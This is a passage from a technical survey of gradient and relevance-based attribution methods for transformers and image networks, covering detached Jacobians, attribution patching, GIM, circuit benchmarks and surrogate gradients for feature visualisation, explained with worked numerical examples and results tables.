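Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. With 64-bit numbers, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. The error shrinks as the precision rises, which suggests it comes from rounding.

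The matrices take a lot of compute for long texts. For a sequence of eight tokens, computing them took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B. Golden also wrote an approximate method that finds only the strongest directions in each matrix and can handle longer inputs.

These directions often correspond to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin".

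### What the exactness is worth

A tiny reconstruction error confirms that freezing these quantities makes the calculation linear. It is weak evidence that the matrices explain the model, because many other matrices would reproduce the same output, just as many sets of scores satisfy conservation. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries, but the output imposes only 3,072 equations on all the matrices together. For a single token, we could build an exact matrix from the input x and output y alone, as yxᵀ/‖x‖², without looking inside the model.

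Golden also shows that the ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of true derivatives, fails to reconstruct the output. This is expected, because the reconstruction generally also needs a constant term. Omitting that term is also why gradient × input gave 18 instead of 9 in the earlier example of x² at x = 3.

The detached Jacobian is a more credible description of the model than an arbitrary exact matrix, because it combines the model's own weights with the attention weights and gates from that input. It also predicts exactly how the output changes when we change the token vectors by any amount while holding every frozen quantity at its recorded value. An ordinary change to the text would alter those quantities too.

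Golden acknowledges that the equivalence holds only at the input used to compute it, but considers this less of a problem for language models, because their inputs are discrete tokens and nobody needs to explore the space between them. However, replacing one token with another is a large change in that space, and the matrices don't predict its effect either.

The resulting matrices also depend on which factor we freeze. In Llama's gated layers, Golden freezes the output of Swish, which leaves the layer linear in the other factor. Freezing that other factor and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would give different matrices but the same output.

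None of these matrices explains why the attention pattern arose. Suppose a model reads "Ann left at six and Bob left at nine. When did Ann leave?" and answers "six". The second "Ann" may have made the model attend to "six" instead of "nine". With the attention weights frozen, "six" can get credit for the information it supplied, but "Ann" gets none for directing attention to it.

As further evidence, Golden used the matrices to steer text. Golden applied a middle layer's detached Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate" to the token vectors of a new prompt and mixed the result into the model's activations. Three models then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge, even when the prompt concerned Arizona or New York.

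This shows that the matrix's output directions carry meaning, but it is weaker evidence about the input directions. At the models' final outputs, a single pair of input and output directions dominated the matrices for the first token. Such a matrix turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output. If the matrices at the middle layers are similar, the steering could succeed even with the wrong input direction.

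### When a correct total says nothing about local changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a broad group of methods can do no better than guessing at how a model behaves near an input. Their result covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus its average over a baseline, which can be a single input or a whole dataset.
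- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

To illustrate the argument with a single input, let A(x) = x/2 and let B(x) be the smaller of x and 3 − x. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so with 0 as the baseline, a complete method must give x = 2 a score of 1 for both functions. But raising x from 2 increases A and decreases B. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which function produced it. With several features, linearity prevents a method from avoiding this problem by moving part of the score to another feature.

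The theorem requires that the feature can vary in an interval around the input, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes we are asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Suppose we want to tell two local behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, using only the attribution. Under these conditions, the sensitivity and specificity of any such test (its success rates on the two behaviours) add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. These are worst-case rates over all models in the class, so the theorem doesn't show that attribution scores fail on a typical trained network.

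The true gradient avoids this problem for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient, where it exists, can perfectly distinguish a model that barely responds to a feature from one that responds more strongly.

Other results from Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that failures aren't limited to the worst case. For models of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, complete and linear scores have the wrong sign for the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline. In experiments on trained networks that varied single features by up to 10% of their range, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing about the effects. The gradient did better on some simple tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times to answer it.

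The theorem doesn't directly cover the frozen rules, whose scores can depend on how the model is written, but the two-function argument still applies whenever a rule gives a single input the score f(x) − f(0). For example, the frozen gate's score at z = −2 equals the output, but its slope has the wrong sign.

This matters when researchers use relevance to measure sensitivity. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies relevance rules to transformers trained for forecasting, and uses the average size of a variable's relevance in place of its average squared derivative. The two can rank variables differently. For f = x₁² + 1.5x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the derivatives are 2 and 1.5, so the output is more sensitive to x₁. With halving, the relevances are 1 and 1.5, so x₂ ranks first.

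### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) freezes parts of a transformer to map the steps of its computation. It first replaces the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features, which are units meant to be easier to interpret. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Anthropic calls the transformer with this substitution a replacement model. Unlike the replacement models of Li and Subramani described earlier, it changes the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

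For a particular prompt, the researchers then fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model. They add correction terms for the transcoder's errors so that the output matches the original model's. The paths between features are now linear, and the researchers can draw them as a graph in which each edge shows how much one feature contributes directly to another. They remove the parts of the graph that hardly affect the output and label the remaining features.

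Suppose a feature on an earlier token has activation 2, the attention weight to that token is 0.6, and the remaining weights on the path multiply to 1.5. Its edge to a feature on a later token is 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8. If another feature on the later token contributes −0.8 and nothing else contributes, the later feature receives 1.0. The sum is exact, but the graph holds the attention weight fixed at 0.6. Removing the words that drew attention to the earlier token would change that weight, and the graph wouldn't show how.

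We also can't tell from the frozen graph whether a large change would switch a feature on or off, because each edge describes only a contribution to the input of the feature's activation function.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used the same kind of linearity. It connected transcoders through the attention layers' value paths and found a circuit with only one forward and one backward pass.

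### Explaining the attention pattern

To explain an attention weight, we can start with the attention score, which is a query times a key. If several features contribute to each, the score splits exactly into contributions from pairs of one query feature and one key feature. Suppose two features add 2 and 1 to the query, and two others add 3 and −1 to the key. The score is 3 × 2 = 6, and the four pairs contribute 6, −2, 3 and −1.

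A large contribution to a token's score doesn't necessarily raise its attention weight, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a pair of features adds 6 to every token's score, the weights stay the same. An explanation therefore has to compare the chosen token with the others.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) developed ACC++, a method for finding out why each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) attends where it does. ACC++ looks for signals, the parts of the tokens' vectors that cause attention between a particular pair of tokens. Franco and colleagues trace these signals to the components responsible for them, using a single forward pass and no replacement model.

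Sending the true gradient through the softmax can also miss the cause of an attention pattern. If sⱼ is the weight on token j and gⱼ is the derivative of the logit with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the attention score is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Suppose two tokens with value 1 share all the attention equally, and a third token has value 0. Lowering the attention score of one of the first two tokens only moves attention to the other, which has the same value, so the output's derivative with respect to that score is zero. Lowering both scores far enough would move attention to the third token and reduce the output from 1 to 0. AttnLRP's softmax rule relies on the same derivative, so it gives both scores zero relevance.

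Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They leave the forward pass unchanged but recompute the softmax in the backward pass with a setting that makes the weights more equal. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the surrogate for each of the first two scores is 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08. This value is wrong for a small change in either score, but it reflects that the two scores matter together. They chose this change by experiment, looking for a rule that approximated the effect of removing several attention scores at once.

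## Do surrogate scores predict what interventions do?

Researchers who explain a language model usually want to know what happens when they replace one of its components or delete part of its input. The true gradient describes only infinitely small changes, so a surrogate rule may predict the effects of these larger ones better. Several surrogates do much better, but one of the most successful does worse than the gradient when researchers change one component at a time instead of many.

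### Activation patching and its shortcut

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in a relevant detail. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use two prompts that ask which country a city is in, one about Barcelona and one about Beijing. They run the model on the Barcelona prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation from the Beijing prompt, and measure the change in the log-probability of "Spain".

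If M(a) is the output as a function of that component's activation a, and a′ is the activation from the other prompt, the effect is

Δ = M(a′) − M(a).

Attribution patching estimates this as (a′ − a) · g, where g is the backward signal at the component.

Activation patching is the usual reference standard because it runs the real model and uses activations that the model produces. But testing every component can take many forward passes. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

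### Where a single gradient fails

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching with the true gradient misses important components. One is saturated attention. Suppose two tokens have attention scores 6 and 0 and values 1 and 0. The first token's weight is 0.9975, so the output is 0.9975. Patching the first token's score to 0 lowers the output to 0.5. The gradient at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.015 instead of 0.4975.

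Their correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. In this example the result is exact. Correcting every query and key in a model takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other reason is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% makes it −9.9 and reduces the estimated total to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the signal through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, which raises the average enough to reveal the component. This procedure is itself a surrogate rule, meant to find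 components rather than measure their effects.

After ranking the components, Kramár and colleagues apply real activation patching to those at the top. This exposes any overestimates, so the main risk is missing an important component that was ranked too low. To limit that risk, they also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper bound on the effects they may have missed. On models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other methods they tried, and the corrections reduced the compute further.

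*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats the error more generally, as a result of curvature. If M(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 3 to 4, the output rises by 7, but the gradient predicts a rise of 6. The difference of 1 is half the second derivative times the square of the change. Zhang and Wang compute this term for a whole network with one additional backward pass, using true derivatives throughout.

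Most of the curvature came from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

Activation patching ranked one attention head in GPT-2 7th in importance, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Correcting attribution patching with the second-order term raised the head to 12th. The correction can overshoot for very large patches, so in those cases Zhang and Wang split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one.

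### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the formula for attribution patching but compute g with relevance rules, a method they call relevance patching (RelP). Like attribution patching, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

They tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They built 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles, and measured effects as changes in the difference between the names' logits. The table shows how well estimates from the true gradient (listed first) and RelP (second) correlated with activation patching. The residual stream is the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

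| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
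| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

The improvement was largest for MLP outputs, especially in GPT-2 Large. For attention outputs, RelP changed the correlation by less than 0.04 in six of the eight models, and in GPT-2 Small it made the estimates slightly worse. RelP's correlations were also much lower in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, than in the others.

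The normalisation layers may explain much of the gain. RelP treats the divisor in these layers as a constant. Suppose a layer divides a vector by its length, and a patch changes the vector from (3, 4) to (5, 0). Both have length 5, so the first output rises from 0.6 to 1. RelP holds the divisor at 5 and correctly predicts a rise of 2/5 = 0.4. The true gradient predicts 0.64 because the length starts to fall as the vector moves from (3, 4) towards (5, 0), and the gradient extrapolates that fall.

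The frozen rule is exact here because the patch doesn't change the vector's length. Prompts that differ only in the order of two names probably produce vectors of similar length, which would favour RelP. If the patch instead doubled the vector to (6, 8), the output would stay at 0.6. The gradient would correctly predict no change, but the frozen rule would predict a rise of 0.6.

RelP differs from the true gradient in only a few places. It freezes the gates in activation functions. In Qwen2 and Gemma2, which have gated layers, it also halves the signal at the gating products. It sends the true gradient through the attention weights and uses the basic relevance rule for linear layers. None of these rules discards negative signals, as guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule do, so RelP's high correlations are not evidence for those two methods.

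A high correlation can also hide errors. Estimates that are all ten times too large still have a correlation of 1 with the true effects. A few components with very large effects can determine the correlation. The estimates are therefore more reliable for ranking components than for predicting how much the output will change.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. When they kept a circuit and replaced everything else with average activations, RelP's circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps to RelP's one. This test removes many components together rather than patching them one by one.

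### Removing one attention score or two

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) estimates the effect of removing several components together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* introduced it to deal with attention self-repair, the compensation between attention scores described in the previous section. In the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 (dividing the scores by 2), halves the signal at products, and freezes the normalisation divisors.

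Suppose three tokens have attention scores (6, 6, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). The first two tokens share almost all the attention, and the output is 0.9988. Setting one of the high scores to 0 lowers the output only to 0.9975, because the other token then gets almost all the attention. Setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.667.

The derivative with respect to either high score is 0.499 × 0.0012, or about 0.0006. At temperature 2, the weights become 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024, and the surrogate is 0.488 × 0.024 / 2, or about 0.006. (The division by 2 comes from rescaling the scores.) Multiplying each number by the change of 6 gives the estimated drop in output:

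| Scores set to 0 | Actual drop | Estimate from true gradient | Estimate at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high score | 0.0012 | 0.0037 | 0.036 |
| Both high scores | 0.332 | 0.0074 | 0.071 |

The surrogate captures about a fifth of the joint effect, while the gradient captures about a fiftieth. When only one score is removed, however, the gradient's estimate is three times too large and the surrogate's is 29 times too large. The correction by Kramár and colleagues would give exactly 0.0012 for the single score, so the surrogate and the correction both change how the same softmax is handled, but to predict different interventions.

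A researcher who wants to know whether the model depends on these tokens will probably care about the joint effect, but predicting the result of changing one score requires the individual effect. Edin and colleagues assume that an intervention always changes all the interacting scores, and acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and models.

The direction of patching matters for the same reason. Suppose a second prompt gives scores of (0, 0, 0) with the same values. Copying one of these zeros into the first run lowers the output by 0.0012, so the score seems unimportant. But copying one high score from the first run into the second raises the output from 0.667 to 0.9975, nearly the whole difference between the prompts' outputs. Researchers use both directions, so even activation patching can give two very different measures of a component's importance.

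Attention self-repair is common in real models. Edin and colleagues looked for cases where important attention weights were shared among tokens with similar effects on the output. They found such cases in every input they tried, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, recomputing the softmax estimated the effect of removing the two largest scores more accurately than the gradient did.

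Zhang and Wang tested how well GIM predicts the effect of removing individual components. They measured each method's average error on the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The name task is the one used for RelP, and in the year task the model must give a year later than a given one.

| Model and task | True gradient | GIM | Second-order correction, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
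|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 54.7% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 77.7% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 30.6% | 3.5% | – |

GIM was significantly worse than the true gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. Scale may be part of the reason, since this measure penalises a method when all its estimates are too small, and halving reduces the signal at each product. But scale cannot be the only reason, because on the year task in GPT-2, GIM had a slightly lower error than the gradient and still identified fewer of the most important attention heads.

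The two methods with the lowest errors use true derivatives. The failure of ordinary attribution patching therefore doesn't prove that the chain rule has to change, because computing more derivatives can also solve the problem. But this can be slow. Zhang and Wang estimated that computing integrated gradients separately for each attention head would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours.

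### What a circuit benchmark measures

GIM did much better on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods for finding circuits. A method scores every connection between components. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones and replaces the activations passing through all the others with values from a different prompt. It then compares the circuit with the full model using

F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

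where m is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers, and "empty" means that every connection has been replaced. If m is 3 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 6 for some circuit, then F = 9/6 = 1.5.

The benchmark calculates F for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The main score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve. A second score, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Edin and colleagues report these averages over four models and several tasks:

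| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| True gradient | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

Circuits that reproduced the full model's behaviour exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1. To score higher, a method has to leave out connections that favour the wrong answer, so that the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does. A high CPR is therefore evidence that a method separates helpful connections from harmful ones, but the circuits it finds may behave quite differently from the model.

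On CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model, GIM only tied with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues object that CMD uses the absolute values of the scores, so a method that correctly detects a strong negative connection has to include it in the circuit, which can lower F and worsen the result. The objection is reasonable, but GIM still has a clear advantage only on CPR.

The benchmark removes thousands of connections together, which also helps explain why GIM can do well here and badly at predicting single removals. Knowing each connection's individual effect exactly isn't enough to score well. Edge activation patching measures the effect of replacing each connection separately, without gradient approximation. On the name task in GPT-2, its CPR was 2.30, compared with 2.24 for GIM. But on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scored 1.21 to GIM's 2.02 on the name task, and 0.85 to GIM's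 2.47 on multiple-choice questions.

### Which changes produce the improvement?

Edin and colleagues tested the parts of GIM separately on the task of scoring input tokens. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output as they replace the highest-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average fall as they replace the lowest-ranked tokens, so lower is better. The table averages their results for five models on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles.

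| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Without halving | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| True gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 |

Most of the improvement came from halving and freezing, which relevance methods for transformers already used. Recomputing the softmax, the change designed to correct self-repair, added little, and its effect varied between datasets. Removing this step lowered comprehensiveness from 0.63 to 0.50 for Qwen-2.5 3B on hate-speech detection, but raised it from 0.51 to 0.62 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on checking facts against Wikipedia.

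Edin and colleagues expected these results to carry over to circuits, because both uses rely on the same backward pass. If the results do carry over, self-repair is a real weakness of the gradient but not the main reason GIM succeeds on the benchmark.

The rules were partly a product of this kind of testing. Edin and colleagues chose the softmax change by experiment, looking for explanations that did well on such measures and for a good approximation of joint removal. They chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on two of the study's six datasets, so good results for those combinations are less surprising. GIM also did well on models and tasks that played no part in this choice, including the circuit benchmark, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain its results. Still, choosing a rule because it predicts joint removal mainly justifies trusting it to predict joint removal.

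### Learned masks

Researchers can also train scores directly to do well on a particular intervention. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn the scores by gradient descent. At each training step, they pick a random circuit size, partly replace the activations of low-scoring components with values from another prompt, and adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because the size varies during training, a single ranking works for circuits of many sizes.

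This method leads the benchmark's official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test data, it also significantly outperformed versions of GIM and AttnLRP that Arora and colleagues tuned.

The training objective is close to what the benchmark measures, so the result is fair evidence that optimisation finds circuits that do better on this test than those found by a fixed backward rule. It is weaker evidence that the learned scores describe the original computation. An average of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the correct answer several times as strongly as the full model did.

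Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR, because a very high F at one circuit size can make up for poor results at another, and because half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model. They therefore propose compactness, which measures only whether the circuit still prefers the correct answer and gives more weight to small circuits. Integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better on this measure than the standard version of their method.

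Some of their results suggest that the learned scores reflect more than the benchmark. Rankings learned on one task often worked on related tasks. For example, the rankings for the subtraction, addition and months tasks all gave high scores to the same two attention heads, which earlier research had also identified. The learned rankings agreed with those of weak gradient methods about attention heads but not about MLP blocks. RelP had also made its largest improvements on MLP outputs, so two very different methods locate the gradient's errors in the same part of the model. AttnLRP's rankings were among the closest to the learned ones.

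### Deleting parts of an image

Image researchers usually test attribution maps by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how quickly the output falls. *Playing the Network Backward* reports this test on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 565 images. The deletion score is the area under the output curve as the first 20% of the image is removed, so lower is better. The localisation score measures how well the map locates the object.

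| Method | Deletion score | Localisation score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 8.08 | 0.411 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 7.02 | 0.517 | 1.12 |
| αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 6.97 | 0.509 | 0.10 |
| γ rule | 6.64 | 0.644 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.644 | 0.10 |
| αβ rule adapted for localisation | 7.48 | 0.711 | 0.17 |

AttnLRP improves on the true gradient's score by much more than the statistical uncertainty. SmoothGrad, which averages true gradients, achieved nearly two thirds of that improvement but took about ten times as long as AttnLRP. Noise therefore seems to account for much of the true gradient's poor score, and a surrogate rule is a faster way to reduce that noise.

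The map that located objects best was worse than AttnLRP at predicting the effects of deleting pixels. This could happen if the classifier also uses the background, because a map confined to the object would miss background pixels that affect its output.

Deleting pixels creates images unlike those in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid this problem. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new classifier on the result, and measured the loss of accuracy. Guided backpropagation, the true gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

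This was an early sign that sharp maps might be poor guides to importance. But the new classifier, as in the retraining experiments on RectGrad, may keep its accuracy by relying on different pixels from the original one, such as those of a dog's tail instead of its ears.

### The right output by a different route

Even when an explanation predicts the output correctly, the model may reach that output in an unusual way. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They studied insertion tests, which start with a blank or altered image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first. If the map ranks the pixels well, the original prediction should return quickly.

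Maps optimised directly for this test achieved the highest insertion scores in the study, but they consisted of scattered fragments. The method could produce the target prediction even from a completely black image.

To find out whether the restored pixels worked through the original computation, Zhang and McMillan looked at the last block of features in each convolutional network. Starting with the complete image, they switched off the channels that supported the prediction most, one at a time, until its probability had fallen by at least half. They then repeated the insertion test with the same channels switched off and calculated

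ρ = insertion score without the channels / original insertion score.

If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.64, for example, ρ is 0.8. For the optimised maps, ρ was about 0.79 to 0.82. The fragments kept around four fifths of their score without channels whose removal had at least halved the probability for the complete image, so they must have reached the same prediction largely through other features.

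The remedy, called ClipGrad, is another change to the backward pass. While the map is being optimised, ClipGrad blocks any signal that would push an internal activation further from its value on the complete image. For example, if a unit has activation 2 on the complete image and 3 on the partly restored one, ClipGrad blocks signals that would raise the activation further and passes signals that would lower it. Like guided backpropagation, it sets some signals to zero according to their sign and the unit's activation, but it uses the signals only to search for a map, not as measures of importance.

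Zhang and McMillan report that ClipGrad made the maps depend on the original channels again and kept insertion scores high. The strictest version preserved the original activations best, but a looser one kept more of the gain in insertion score. The ρ test is better evidence of the renewed dependence than activation similarity is, because ClipGrad directly controls that similarity.

Learned masks for language models could in principle have the same problem, because they too are optimised to keep an answer while activations elsewhere in the model are replaced. A similar check would disable the components that matter most in the full model and test whether the circuit still gives its answer.

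### Comparing scores with known biology

Some researchers compare attributions with knowledge from outside the model. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to two families of models that identify cell types from gene activity. The two families are Cell2Sentence, which gives a language model an ordered list of a cell's most active genes, and scGPT, a transformer built for gene data.

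The researchers checked whether the genes with the highest relevance were known markers of the predicted cell type. Ranking genes by relevance identified the markers far better than ranking them by activity. For subtypes of blood cells, the match was also better when the model's prediction was correct. These results make it unlikely that the scores merely copy the input. However, a known marker may have little influence on a particular model, so the match doesn't establish what would happen if someone removed the gene.

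In Cell2Sentence, relevance was concentrated near the start of the gene list. The most active genes come first, so the model may use them because they are informative or because of their position. Moving a gene later in the list and running the model again would help separate these explanations, although the new position would also encode lower activity for that gene.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues also created artificial data for 128 genes with a known network of influences, and trained a model to predict the effects of disturbing one gene. They compared the relevance scores with the true network and with scores from untrained models. The conclusions depended strongly on the baseline and on which influences they treated as known.

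The trained model captured the main direction of the cells' responses, but its error across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for predicting the average disturbed cell. If a relevance score misses a gene's true influence, either the model never learned that influence or the relevance rule failed to show it. Changing the gene in the input and measuring the model's response would distinguish the two.

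## Redirected ReLU and other changed gradients for generating images

Researchers use feature visualisation to find out what a unit in a network detects. It generates an image that activates the unit strongly. This image is itself the explanation, whereas an attribution map scores the pixels of an existing image. Some feature visualisation tools also change the backward pass, but they use the changed gradient only to update the image.

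*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise. Each step computes the derivative of the target activation with respect to every pixel, then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation. Most of the paper's images took 2,560 steps. The target can be a single unit, a whole feature map or a class logit.

Optimising an image to activate a unit helps to separate what causes the unit's response from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Searching a dataset for the images that activate the unit most is simpler, but if those photographs all show dogs on grass, the unit may be responding to the dogs or to the grass.

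### When the search cannot start

The noise image may leave many ReLUs inactive. If every path from the target back to the pixels passes through an inactive ReLU, the true gradient is zero at every pixel and the image never changes.

Lucid, the software library that Olah and colleagues released with their article, has a surrogate rule for this case called redirected ReLU. A documented version for PyTorch, *Source code for visual.redirect_relu*, applies it as follows, separately for each image and each layer:

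1. Compute what the true gradient would pass back.
2. If any of the result is nonzero, pass it back unchanged.
3. If all of it is zero, pass back the incoming signals at the inactive units instead, except those that would push a unit's input even lower.

The software minimises a loss, here the negative of the target activation. It moves each quantity against its gradient, so a positive signal lowers a unit's input and a negative signal raises it. At an inactive unit, the rule therefore blocks positive signals and passes negative ones.

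Suppose the target is ReLU(2x − 4) and the search starts at x = 1. The ReLU's input, or pre-activation, is −2 and its output is 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to that output is −1. The ReLU's true gradient is 0 here, so x would stay at 1. Redirected ReLU passes the −1 back instead, and multiplying by the weight of 2 gives a gradient of −2 at x. With a step size of 0.3, x rises to 1.6 and the pre-activation to −0.8. The next step takes x to 2.2 and the pre-activation to 0.4. The unit is then active, so redirected ReLU uses the true gradient.

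If the same unit *lowered* the target, the signal would be +1 and the rule would block it, because the unit is already off. If another unit in the layer were active and received any signal, the rule would return to the true gradient for the whole layer. The unit at −2 would then get no gradient, so the rule can restart a stalled search without reviving every inactive unit.

The PyTorch version uses the rule only for the first 16 steps, then switches to ordinary ReLUs. Sixteen steps may not be enough. In the example, a step size of 0.01 raises the pre-activation by 0.04 per step, so it reaches only −1.36 before the search stalls again.

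### Guiding a search and scoring its result

The redirected signal would be wrong as an attribution because it gives x an effect at x = 1, where small changes in x do nothing. It is useful as a search direction, and its errors matter less there because the resulting image is evaluated with the unchanged forward pass. If the final image gives the unit an activation of 50, that is true of the model regardless of the rule used to find the image.

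A surrogate can even have the wrong sign and still improve the search. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, study functions whose best input is known to be a white image. One of them, for a single pixel between −1 (black) and 1 (white), is

f(x) = L(x) + L(−0.2x),

where L is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope, here 0.1, instead of setting them to zero. A white pixel gives 0.98 and a black one gives 0.1. But for negative x, the true slope is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so a search that starts at −0.5 moves to black and stops there.

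ProxyGrad leaves the forward pass unchanged and uses a larger slope for negative inputs in the backward pass. With a backward slope of 0.3, the surrogate gradient at x = −0.5 is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. This has the wrong sign, so the activation first falls from 0.05 to 0. Once x is positive, the activation rises until the pixel is white.

Linse and colleagues then generated images for the classes of ResNet-18, a trained image classifier with ordinary ReLUs. They made every step the same length, so any difference comes from the steps' direction. In some runs they also blurred and slightly rotated the image after each step, which favours patterns that survive small changes. The table shows the approximate average activation of the target class, measured with the original network.

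| Steps | Blur and rotation | True gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | Yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | No | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | Yes | 100 | 130 |

ProxyGrad found stronger images in all four settings. Using leaky ReLUs in both passes did worse than the true gradient, presumably because the search then optimised a different network from the one that scored the images.

### Which strong image does the search find?

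Many images can activate a unit strongly, and the backward rule can affect which one the search reaches. Olah and colleagues discuss this effect for milder changes that transform the true gradient, for example by blurring it. Such a transformation is equivalent to measuring distances between images differently. The images that activate the unit most strongly stay the same, but the search may end at a different one.

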